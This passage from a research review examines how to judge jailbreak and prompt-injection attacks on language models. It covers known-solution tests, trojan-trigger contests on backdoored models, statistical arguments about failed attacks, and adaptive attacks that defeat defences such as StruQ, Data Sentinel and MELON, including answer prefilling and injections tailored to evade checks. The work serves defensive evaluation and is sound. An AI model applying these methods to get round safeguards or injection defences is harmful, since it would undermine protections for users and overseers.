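The targets had a probability of about one in a million over the sequences tried. Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of problems, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and had to force outputs of different lengths. They used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have cost too much. When both attacks did badly, they also let them use more tokens than the known solution needed. The average pass rates were:

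| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

Brute force scores 100 per cent by construction, since it supplied the solutions. A rough calculation gives a better sense of how hard the problems were. If one sequence in a million works, the chance that a million random tries include at least one that does is

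$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

Blind guessing on that scale should therefore solve well over half of the problems, while ARCA, which uses gradients to guide its search, solved about one in nine. The comparison is fair only if both make a similar number of model calls, because an attack that makes far fewer may have failed only because it stopped too early.

The test only partly answered the original question. When an attack misses 89 per cent of known solutions, its failure is very little evidence of robustness, so the low figures for Vicuna did not show whether Vicuna was robust or vulnerable. The test used GPT-2, which is not an aligned model, and harmless target tokens. Carlini and colleagues plausibly argued that attacks which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on harder models, but they did not test this. Each problem also required one exact output. Someone seeking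 a jailbreak can usually accept many different answers, so suitable inputs may be much more common than one in a million.

The researchers avoided calling the attacks faulty, since ARCA and GBDA mostly did what they were designed to do. The new problems were harder because fixed text separated the attacker's tokens from the output, as it does in a chat.

### The image experiment and the conjecture

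Models that accept pictures as well as text gave Carlini and colleagues another reason to suspect the attacks. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient methods that had worked well on image classifiers. The researchers ran ordinary projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps on three such systems (Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter). Every attack made the system produce the toxic text they had chosen.

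Mini GPT-4 is the most informative of the three because its developers used Vicuna, unchanged, as its language model. Nearly all the text attacks on Vicuna had failed, but attacks succeeded once the attacker could send it pictures. The language model receives a picture as a series of vectors, where the vectors for tokens would normally go. The experiment therefore proved that some vectors make Vicuna produce toxic text, but not that any sequence of real tokens does, because tokens correspond to only a limited set of vectors.

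Carlini and colleagues conjectured from the two experiments that a better text attack might be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They added that future attacks should at least pass their tests before anyone considers them reliable.

Andy Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture a month later when they published GCG, which became a standard way to jailbreak aligned models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small aligned model from Google. They optimised each suffix on a single harmful instruction and then tried the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

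The recommendation had less effect. No one seems to have published a run of GCG, or of any later attack, on the test cases that Carlini and colleagues built. GCG finds jailbreaks that ARCA and GBDA missed, but these successes do not show how many it misses.

### Recovering a hidden input

The nearest substitute comes from research on reconstructing a prompt from a model's output. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens and ran each through a small model trained on children's stories. They then tested whether several search methods could find the input using the model's weights and output. A solution always existed because each output had come from one. They tuned each method beforehand and gave the main ones similar computing time, which for GCG meant about 490,000 runs of the model per problem.

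In the main version of the task, the methods had access to the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary at one position of the output. GCG recovered the exact input in 11.8 per cent of cases and ARCA in 10.1 per cent. SODA, the new method that Skapars and colleagues proposed, recovered it in 79.5 per cent. In their checks, no other input reproduced the full scores, so when GCG missed the exact input, it had failed to find any solution.

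GCG would not necessarily miss 88 per cent of jailbreaks, because a problem with a single solution is about as hard as such a test can be. A method's rank also depends on the task. PEZ, another gradient-based search, beat GCG when the scores were available (14.1 per cent) but did worse when the methods had only 25 tokens of output text to work from (0.9 per cent against 1.7). Still, the experiment shows how many solutions a stronger search can find when GCG finds none.

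Even SODA did badly on longer inputs. On the small model, its success rate was 100 per cent for inputs of up to three tokens but 13.6 per cent for inputs of ten. On the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, it recovered no inputs of nine or ten tokens. Published GCG suffixes are often about 20 tokens long, so SODA cannot be used to check attacks at that length.

Skapars and colleagues also used their pass rates to interpret failed searches. Suppose someone accuses a company's model of writing an offensive text. The company can search for an input that would have produced it, and a failed search is some evidence that no such input exists. Since SODA finds about 90 per cent of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, Skapars and colleagues conclude "with 90% confidence" that any input the search misses has a different length.

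The 90 per cent is really the rate at which SODA finds inputs that exist, and the confidence also depends on how likely such an input was beforehand. At even odds, a failed search makes it about 91 per cent likely that no four-token input exists. If one was 99 per cent sure at the outset that such an input existed, the figure is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.09.$$

Evaluators who already expect a model to have jailbreaks should not change their minds much after one failed attack, even if the attack usually finds solutions that are known to exist.

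### Brute force on a larger scale

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, came closest to repeating the brute-force design. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds through three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and counted how often the models output each token. They then selected rare outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each search method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so few that random sampling would usually find nothing. One method chose its token swaps using a technique from GCG.

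The methods had to estimate how probable an output was, not merely find one input that produced it. They drew inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours promising ones, and then corrected for the bias. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $t$ is the target output, the true probability is

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

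A search that never produces the target gives an estimate of zero, and Wu and Hilton write that many of their methods often gave this estimate. On average, the two search methods beat both random sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values without finding any example. The GCG-inspired search did better than the other search on the larger models. The scores measure the error of the estimates, so they cannot be compared with ARCA's 11.1 per cent.

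Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which a search is bound to fail. A model could compute a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. One can estimate how often a given code comes out by treating the codes as random, but no feasible search will find an input that produces it. An attack may therefore fail to find a solution that is known to exist because no feasible attack could find it.

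### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Contests to find hidden triggers offer more data. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The organisers wanted to learn whether people can discover such tampering, but because they planted the triggers themselves, the contests also test attacks on problems with known solutions.

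The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, trained open models called Pythia to output 100 target texts in response to 1,000 triggers, ten for each text. Many of the targets were destructive computer commands. Entrants received the models' weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to submit triggers for the other 80.

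Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. The first, the reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR), measures how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received a submitted trigger. The second, recall, measures how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones. For one target, with planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ and a set $S$ of submitted triggers,

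$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s, t_j),$$

where BLEU is a standard measure of how many short runs of words or tokens two texts share. An attack that finds its own way to produce every target scores 1 on REASR even if it never comes near a planted trigger.

On the smaller of the two models, with 1.4 billion parameters, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Recall of the planted triggers | Success in producing the target (REASR) |
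|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The recall figures are close to chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the published triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they happen to share some words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a random score of 0.14 and expresses doubt that such methods are suitable for auditing models.

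Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who were in the team that won on the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant identified the planted triggers. One of their experiments suggests why. They started a GCG search at planted triggers and checked whether it moved away. It stayed at the planted trigger in about 33 per cent of cases in the final version of the model, and in only 5.5 per cent in an earlier version. In all the other cases, a slightly different string produced the target with higher probability, so an attack that looks for the most effective string would leave the planted trigger even if it started there.

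These unplanned alternatives are a problem when the goal is to recover a planted trigger, but they count as solutions when the goal is to measure an attack's strength, so REASR is the relevant score for that purpose. Skapars and colleagues measured how common such alternatives are on their small model. When they fixed only one token of the output, 98.2 per cent of the working inputs that SODA found differed from the original. That share fell to 15 per cent when they fixed 25 tokens and to zero when they fixed 50.

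The gap between the two GCG rows is more relevant to jailbreak testing than the recall scores. With the public code, GCG almost never produced the target. The winning team used the same basic attack but changed the quantity the search maximises and tuned the settings, and scored 0.987. The tuning alone cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. An evaluator who had run only the public version, with no known solution to check it against, could easily have concluded that the model resisted GCG. Straznickas and colleagues complain that papers proposing new attacks often compare them with a badly tuned GCG.

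Planting the triggers may have contributed to their success. Searches that started from a known trigger for an unrelated target went much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Planting 1,000 triggers had apparently made the model easier to steer. An ordinary aligned model has no such starting points, so a score of 0.987 does not mean that the same attack would find 98.7 per cent of the solutions on other models. However, the organisers had also made the task harder by training the models to resist searches such as GCG.

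*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research problems for AI agents, includes a similar contest on models that write computer code, and it too scores recall and attack success separately.

### The 2024 contest on universal jailbreak backdoors

The targets in the 2023 contest were fixed texts, whereas a jailbreak has to make a model comply with a request. A 2024 contest at the SaTML conference, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), came closer to jailbreaking. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, but tampered with the training data so that each copy learned to comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string. For each model, entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

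The organisers scored answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to rate how safe an answer is. Lower scores meant more harmful answers, and they added up the average scores for the five models. The total was 12.0 without any suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. Five entries had totals above zero, and one of them scored slightly higher than no suffix.

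All 12 teams had the models' weights and were searching for suffixes known to exist, yet most scored far below the planted triggers. A low score from any of those teams would have been poor evidence that a model was safe.

This time the runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found one of the five planted triggers exactly and missed another by a single exclamation mark. The winning team found none exactly, but on one model its suffix scored −7.1 against the planted trigger's −5.2 (lower is better), with no token in common. Another team's suffix for the same model scored −6.0. Rando and colleagues nonetheless call the planted triggers a strong upper bound on undesired behaviour, which fits four of the five models.

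The planted strings were probably easier to recover than in 2023 because they were far more powerful than most alternatives. The organisers put them in a quarter of the training data, and each had to work on every request rather than on a single target. The two leading teams also had help that an evaluator of a real model would lack. All five models came from the same original, so the teams could compare them and see which tokens' internal representations had shifted most. This narrowed the search on four of the models from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The organisers had also announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which let Mitka guess missing words. Rando and colleagues call for future methods that do not rely on such comparisons.

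The third-placed team did not rely on them and combined a genetic algorithm with GCG. Its total of −20.4 may better indicate what a search could do on a single model.

### Detecting a trigger without recovering it

People can sometimes tell that a model contains a trigger without being able to identify it. TrojAI, a US government research programme, gave teams collections of clean and tampered models to sort. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that two teams separated the two groups perfectly in a round on language models. Both used trigger inversion, a search for an input that causes the suspicious behaviour. According to the report, inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output. The 2023 challenge had ten triggers for each target output.

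Skapars and colleagues later recovered six planted triggers exactly from an early version of the 2023 challenge's smaller model, each in under 1,000 steps. They gave SODA the scores that the model assigned to possible output tokens after the trigger, while the contestants had only the target texts. An auditor could get those scores only by running the model on the trigger or from someone who had done so.

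### When the target is secret too

Entrants in the 2023 and 2024 contests knew what they wanted the model to do, but the trading firm Jane Street withheld this information in a contest it launched in February 2026. It published three large models, each with a hidden behaviour, and asked people to identify the behaviour and its trigger. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* identifies the models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It reports that prompting and examining the models' internal activity failed, and that other white-box methods then led to partial progress.

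According to the firm's own results, as relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. But Adam Kruger (2026), an entrant, claims in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three.

About 15 people solved an easier warm-up problem. Its planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but according to Jane Street the model often reacted to general mentions of pi. Here too, training had made the model respond to inputs that the organisers never intended, and this time an entrant could come across one without a search algorithm.

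## Should an attack have to find known solutions before its failures count?

When Carlini and colleagues recommended that attacks should pass their tests before anyone relies on them, they were drawing on a short argument:

1. A failed attack is evidence that a defence is robust only if the attack would probably have succeeded had the defence been vulnerable.
2. An attack that misses solutions known to exist has not shown that it would probably succeed on a vulnerable defence.
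3. Its failures elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The first premise matters when someone treats a failed attack as evidence about attacks that nobody ran. A company that expects its users only to paste in prompts they found online may see no need for a stronger attack. It is claiming only that its model resists those prompts, which it can test directly by running them.

Most of the serious objections are to the second premise, because testing an attack on known solutions gives indirect evidence of how it would do against a real defence.

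### How much a failure is worth

Suppose that a share $p$ of defences are robust and that an attack breaks a share $w$ of the vulnerable ones. Call $w$ the attack's power. If the attack never appears to break a robust defence, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a defence is robust after the attack has failed:

$$\Pr[\text{robust} \mid \text{attack failed}] = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-w)}.$$

Let $p$ be 10 per cent. The number is invented, but a low one is reasonable, given that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sums up recent work as showing that attackers who know the defence can bypass most existing guardrails. If the attack breaks 11 per cent of vulnerable defences, a failure gives

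$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.89} \approx 0.11,$$

so it has changed almost nothing. If the attack breaks 95 per cent of them, a failure gives

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69.$$

Even then, there is nearly one chance in three that the defence is vulnerable. Getting to 90 per cent would take a power of almost 99 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability:

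| Power of the attack | Start at 1% | Start at 10% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 11% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 95% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

The 11 per cent in this example is ARCA's pass rate on the GPT-2 problems. The formula uses the share of vulnerable chat models that ARCA would break, which nobody knows. A pass rate is only a stand-in for power, and it can mislead. If an attack passes 95 per cent of the test problems but would break only half of the vulnerable defences, an evaluator relying on the test would report 69 per cent when the right answer was 18.

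Running several attacks may add little evidence of robustness, because they may all miss the same defences. If three attacks each break half of the vulnerable defences and their failures are independent, together they miss one in eight, and failure by all three raises the probability that a defence is robust from 10 to 47 per cent. If all three miss the same defences, the probability rises only to 18 per cent, the same as after one failure. Separate pass rates for the three attacks would not show which case applies.

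### Positive controls

Laboratories have long dealt with the same problem by using positive controls, which are samples that should test positive if the test is working. CDC (2023), the US public health agency, describes several in the instructions for its coronavirus test. The laboratory looks for two markers of the virus and for a human gene that any properly taken swab should contain. If it finds neither the virus nor the human gene, the result is invalid, since the swab may have picked up too few cells or the chemistry may have failed. A positive result stands if both markers are found, even without the human gene. Similarly, a successful jailbreak needs no control apart from a check that the answer really was harmful.

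Detecting the human gene shows that the sample contained material to test, but not that the chemicals for detecting the virus work. The laboratory checks those chemicals by running a separate sample of synthetic viral RNA. The CDC warns that a negative result does not rule out infection, even when every control works.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the GPT-2 test. The laboratory looks for the human gene in the patient's own sample, but Carlini and colleagues tested their attacks on one model to interpret failures on another. Zimmermann and colleagues' image-classifier test is closer to the laboratory's practice because it keeps nearly all of the defended model.

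Drug trials show what can replace a positive control. A trial may find that a new drug does as well as an established one, but the two would also look alike if neither worked in that trial. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) calls a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from less effective ones its assay sensitivity. Finding a difference between the drugs demonstrates this ability. When a trial finds no difference, its sponsors have to argue that similar trials regularly detected the established drug's effect and that they ran this one to the same standard.

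An attack's record of breaking similar defences would likewise be reasonable evidence of its power, provided the record is good and the defences really are similar. The FDA notes that in conditions such as depression and anxiety, drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so a finding of no difference there cannot be trusted. Similarity is hard to establish for new defences because their inventors have usually changed something, and attacks on image classifiers often failed when people reused them unchanged on a new design.

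### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases a general account of evidence on the idea behind the first premise. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) argues that a test result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis: the data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must be very unlikely to have passed the test so well if it were false. A failed attack always meets the first condition, because it agrees with the hypothesis that the model is robust. An attack with a power of 11 per cent falls far short of the second, because it would fail 89 per cent of the time even if the model were not robust.

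Mayo rejects the view, which some readers have taken from Karl Popper, that a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough to support a claim. On this account, thousands of hours of attacks support a robustness claim only to the extent that such attacks usually find the flaws that exist. Mayo also applies the second condition to the whole procedure, including choices made after seeing results. If a defender keeps adjusting the attack until a run fails and then publishes that run, a false robustness claim can easily survive, even if the attack does well on known solutions.

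Mayo also warns about comparing a hypothesis with only one rival. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, and so favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite margin, but it is very little evidence that 90 per cent are white. Similarly, a failed attack may nearly refute the claim that a model complies with any request framed as role-play, while leaving open whether the model has rarer weaknesses. The power $w$ above averages over defences with either kind of vulnerability, and an attack will usually have much more power against those with the broad kind.

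Severity describes how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is, and critics object that people want the probability. Dethier (2025) reviews the dispute in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* One critic, Colin Howson, described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, for both sick and healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, although the test looks severe. Mayo answers that statisticians should use a known frequency where one exists, and that severity is for cases where none does. Dethier agrees that this rebuts the charge of fallacy, but finds neither side's argument decisive on whether severity or probability matters more.

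No one has measured how many defences in a random sample are robust, so a starting probability of 10 per cent is a judgement about which people can reasonably differ. Both sides of the dispute would dismiss a weak attack's failure, but they disagree about strong attacks. If an attack with a power of 95 per cent failed, a follower of Mayo could call the robustness claim well tested, while someone who started at 10 per cent would still see a real chance that the claim is false.

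### Does the test resemble the real task?

Making GPT-2 close a bracket is very different from making a current model explain how to build a weapon. Carlini and colleagues replied that aligned models are even harder to attack, but their own results complicate that argument. ARCA got GPT-2 to write a chosen toxic phrase in 67 per cent of attempts, even with the user's question between the attacker's tokens and the answer. It solved far fewer of the test problems on the same model, even when it could use extra tokens. The test problems were evidently much harder than the toxic phrases, so the pass rate on them may understate ARCA's power.

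In another respect, the two tasks are similar. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins its answer with harmful text will go on to write more of it. A token-search attack therefore needs to force only the first few tokens, which is much the same problem as forcing a rare token. This doesn't apply to attacks in which another language model looks for persuasive wording. Such an attacker could fail at bracket puzzles but be very good at jailbreaks, so it would need a different test.

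It is better to build the test of an attack from the defence itself, or from something very close to it, because, as Zimmermann and colleagues argue, an attack's strength is always relative to a particular defence. For language models, the 2024 contest on planted jailbreak triggers is an example to follow, because its targets were aligned models and its known solutions unlocked harmful answers in general.

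Even in a realistic setting, planted solutions can be easier to find than natural ones. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of inputs to other software to make it crash. Since researchers seldom know all the bugs in real software, they often plant some and count how many a fuzzer finds. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 test programs, but none of the 50 real bugs already reported in the same software. The planted bugs tended to lie close to code that ordinary inputs reach, and many needed only a simple trigger, such as a certain number at a certain place in the input.

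An attack that finds every planted solution may therefore still miss the natural ones. But the same result makes a failed test more informative, because if planted bugs are easier to find, a fuzzer that cannot find them is unlikely to find real ones.

### Is the test too easy or too hard?

The meaning of a pass or a failure depends on how hard the test is. According to Maloyan and colleagues, most entrants in the 2023 trigger contest came close to forcing every target output, and even simple black-box evolutionary searches did so. The test was too easy to rank the good attacks, but it did expose badly configured ones, such as the public version of GCG.

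As in the image test, random guessing at the same cost gives a minimum standard. On a problem that one input in a million solves, as many guesses as GCG makes queries in one run would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{256{,}000} \approx 0.23.$$

A pass rate of 25 per cent would therefore be unimpressive for GCG on such problems. An evaluator can also vary the difficulty, for instance from problems that one input in a million solves to problems that one in 10,000 solves, and report how the pass rate changes.

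A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it, and it would then be wrong to call the attack weak. But the attack's failures on real defences would still be little evidence that those defences are robust, because nothing has yet shown that it would have found a jailbreak if one existed. The second premise requires only that such failures are little evidence of robustness, not that the attack is weak.

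### Can anyone build tests with long, natural jailbreaks?

Many real jailbreaks are paragraphs of ordinary prose, and no one can try every paragraph. The main obstacle to finding them by brute force is rarity, because a million random samples will seldom contain an input much rarer than one in a million. Length matters less, since some of the GPT-2 problems already had 20 attacker tokens. Random tokens also don't form sentences. Evaluators could sample fluent prompts from a language model instead, but they would still find only the fairly common solutions.

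People who plant software bugs face a similar trade-off. If they put a bug in code that a recorded run has already reached, they can guarantee that some input triggers it, but the bug will be in code that inputs commonly reach. If they put it in code that no recorded run has reached, they lose the guarantee. In one of the programs that Bundt and colleagues used, the organisers of a bug-finding contest had planted 97 bugs just beyond the code that earlier inputs had reached. The fuzzers found one. Nobody knows how many of the other 96 can be triggered at all, so the low score is hard to interpret.

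Besides using brute force, evaluators can get known solutions by training a trigger into the model, though this risks making the model unnaturally easy to steer. They can also collect jailbreaks that people have already found and check whether the attack finds any that work. These natural jailbreaks avoid much of the problem of resemblance, but they introduce a different bias. Bundt and colleagues describe it for software, where tests based on known bugs favour small improvements on the methods that found those bugs. Likewise, a collection of role-play jailbreaks will make an attack that specialises in role-play look better than it is.

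### What if people tune the attack to the test?

If passing this test becomes a condition of publication, people will tune their attacks until they pass. This happened with LAVA-M, a popular set of programs with planted bugs, used to test fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that its bugs might not resemble real ones. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) noted that modern fuzzers had "solved" planted bugs like these and cited research that found fuzzers tended to overfit.

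Tuning an attack is legitimate in itself, because evaluators should want attacks at their best. The winners of the 2023 contest made GCG far stronger by tuning it. But tuning is misleading when the improvement depends on a quirk of the test, as when contestants started their searches from published triggers that an ordinary model would not have. Evaluators can limit this by drawing new problems after the attack's settings are final, and by running the attack on the real defence with the same settings and budget it used to pass the test. New problems from the same generator will share its quirks, so it is better to build them in more than one way.

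### Three versions of the requirement

"Finding known solutions" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in how much they demand.

The strictest version requires the attack to recover the exact input that the evaluator planted or found. This makes sense for an auditor who wants to know what someone hid in a model, but it is a mistake to measure attack strength this way, because other inputs may work just as well, as some did in both trigger contests. The requirement may also become harder to meet as models grow. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* conjectures that the gap between forcing an output and recovering its trigger widens with model size, though nobody has tested this.

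A more lenient version accepts any valid input in the same search space. Carlini et al. and Zimmermann et al. both used this rule, and it is the defensible one because a jailbreaker only needs some input that works. "The same search space" has to include the attacker's access, the positions and number of tokens they may change, and their budget. Otherwise an attack could pass with resources it will not have against the real defence.

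The third version requires an automated attack to match what human attackers have achieved on the same defence. This comparison uses real jailbreaks against a real target, and people sometimes succeed where automated attacks fail. But it cannot be a general condition, because there is nothing to match until humans have broken the defence, and by then its robustness claim is already false and no one needs to interpret the automated attack's failure. The comparison is most useful afterwards, as part of the attack's track record when someone runs it on the next defence.

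Passing the second version of the test is not sufficient for an attack's failures to count, and it may not be necessary. An evaluator has to show that the attack has power, and a strong record against closely similar defences could show this without any planted solution. Such records are rare for new defences, so in practice the test will often be the only evidence. An attack with neither a pass nor a record can still break defences, as happened in four of the cases that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, but its failures should count for little.

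Passing is never sufficient, even if the test is well calibrated and nobody has tuned the attack to it. The evaluator may run a sound attack with the wrong settings on the real defence, as happened in one of the flawed image evaluations that passed. The natural solutions may also be rarer than the planted ones, or of a different kind. Even if an attack reliably finds 20-token suffixes, its failure is no evidence about whether a patient person could persuade the model to comply through conversation.

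## What happens to reported robustness when the attack is adapted to the defence?

A strong attack can miss a defence's weaknesses because nobody adapted it to that defence. To see how much this matters for language models, Nasr and colleagues adapted an attack to each of twelve published defences, testing two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

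### Static test sets and generic attacks

Nasr and colleagues blame two habits for the gap. The first is testing a defence on a static test set, a fixed list of prompts that worked on some earlier model. These lists are small and public, and developers often build a defence around the same prompts or similar ones. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the model has learned to refuse those patterns. Defences with near-zero rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

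Stored attacks also succeed much less often when replayed against a different model. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved 62 sequences of inputs that had succeeded against one of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and replayed each sequence three times against all three. The replays succeeded 67 per cent of the time against the original target and 12 per cent against the other two. Attacks on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A low score on a static test set may therefore depend on which model the prompts came from.

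A static test can also be too easy to tell defences apart. AgentDojo, a widely used simulation of an assistant that handles email, calendars and bank accounts, includes a standard injection template. Nasr and colleagues found that this template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so any defence added to the model would have received a perfect score. Their search attack broke the undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios. For jailbreaks, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates near zero for static templates against both models in its title. An adaptive tree search succeeded in 5 to 9 per cent of attempts against the three Anthropic models in the study.

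The other habit is to run a well-known automated attack, such as GCG or TAP, with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Researchers testing image classifiers made the same mistake, but Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences even worse than image-classifier testing was a decade earlier.

Researchers who adapted their attacks had been reporting much higher success rates for some time. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached a 100 per cent success rate on 50 harmful requests against every leading model they tried, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request. When a model returned token probabilities, they usually combined a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix that made a compliant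 opening more likely. The Claude models didn't return probabilities, but users could write the first words of the model's answer through Anthropic's interface, which was enough to jailbreak most of those models. R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist the GCG attack, was especially sensitive to prompts that contained an example of a compliant answer.

Earlier studies had reported 61 per cent for R2D2 and 38 per cent for the largest Llama 2 model, but they used different requests and sometimes a different judge. The 100 per cent figures are probably slightly too high, since the judge (GPT-4) produced several false positives on one Claude model. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single method works on all models. For prompt injection, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences, each more than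 half the time.

### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues did not invent a new attack. They describe all of theirs as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to success, selects the best and uses them to update the next proposals. The loop takes four forms, depending on who or what does the proposing:

- The gradient version was ordinary GCG, and they used it on only one defence.
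- In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model without safety training wrote an input, saw the answer and a score, and tried again, five times per session. The researchers had also given it the method section of the paper on the defence.
- In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising inputs from a growing pool, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. A bare yes or no would have given the search nothing to build on until it had already succeeded. Each search could send up to 800 queries.
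- The human version was a public contest.

Stopping an attack too early can make a weak defence look robust. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker's first prompts were simple and all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then quickly improved them until they bypassed the defence.

### Results for the twelve defences

Both jailbreak defences failed almost completely. RPO adds a system prompt optimised against known attacks. On HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98 per cent of the time and the gradient attack 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it every time. The study tested only these two jailbreak defences, so it is mainly evidence about prompt injection.

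Two of the prompt-injection defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Two others, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent, and StruQ failed in every case.

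Four of the defences are filters, separate classifiers meant to detect injections. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 90 to 94 per cent of scenarios against three of them and in 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack got past this check every time. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action, the untrusted text has presumably caused it. The search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker model had no information about MELON, and 95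 per cent when it had details of MELON's design and could write injections that took effect only in the first run.

These figures depend heavily on which model a defence protects. Nasr and colleagues ran the static template and the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios (somewhat fewer for Protect AI) with four models, two of which appear here:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
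|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
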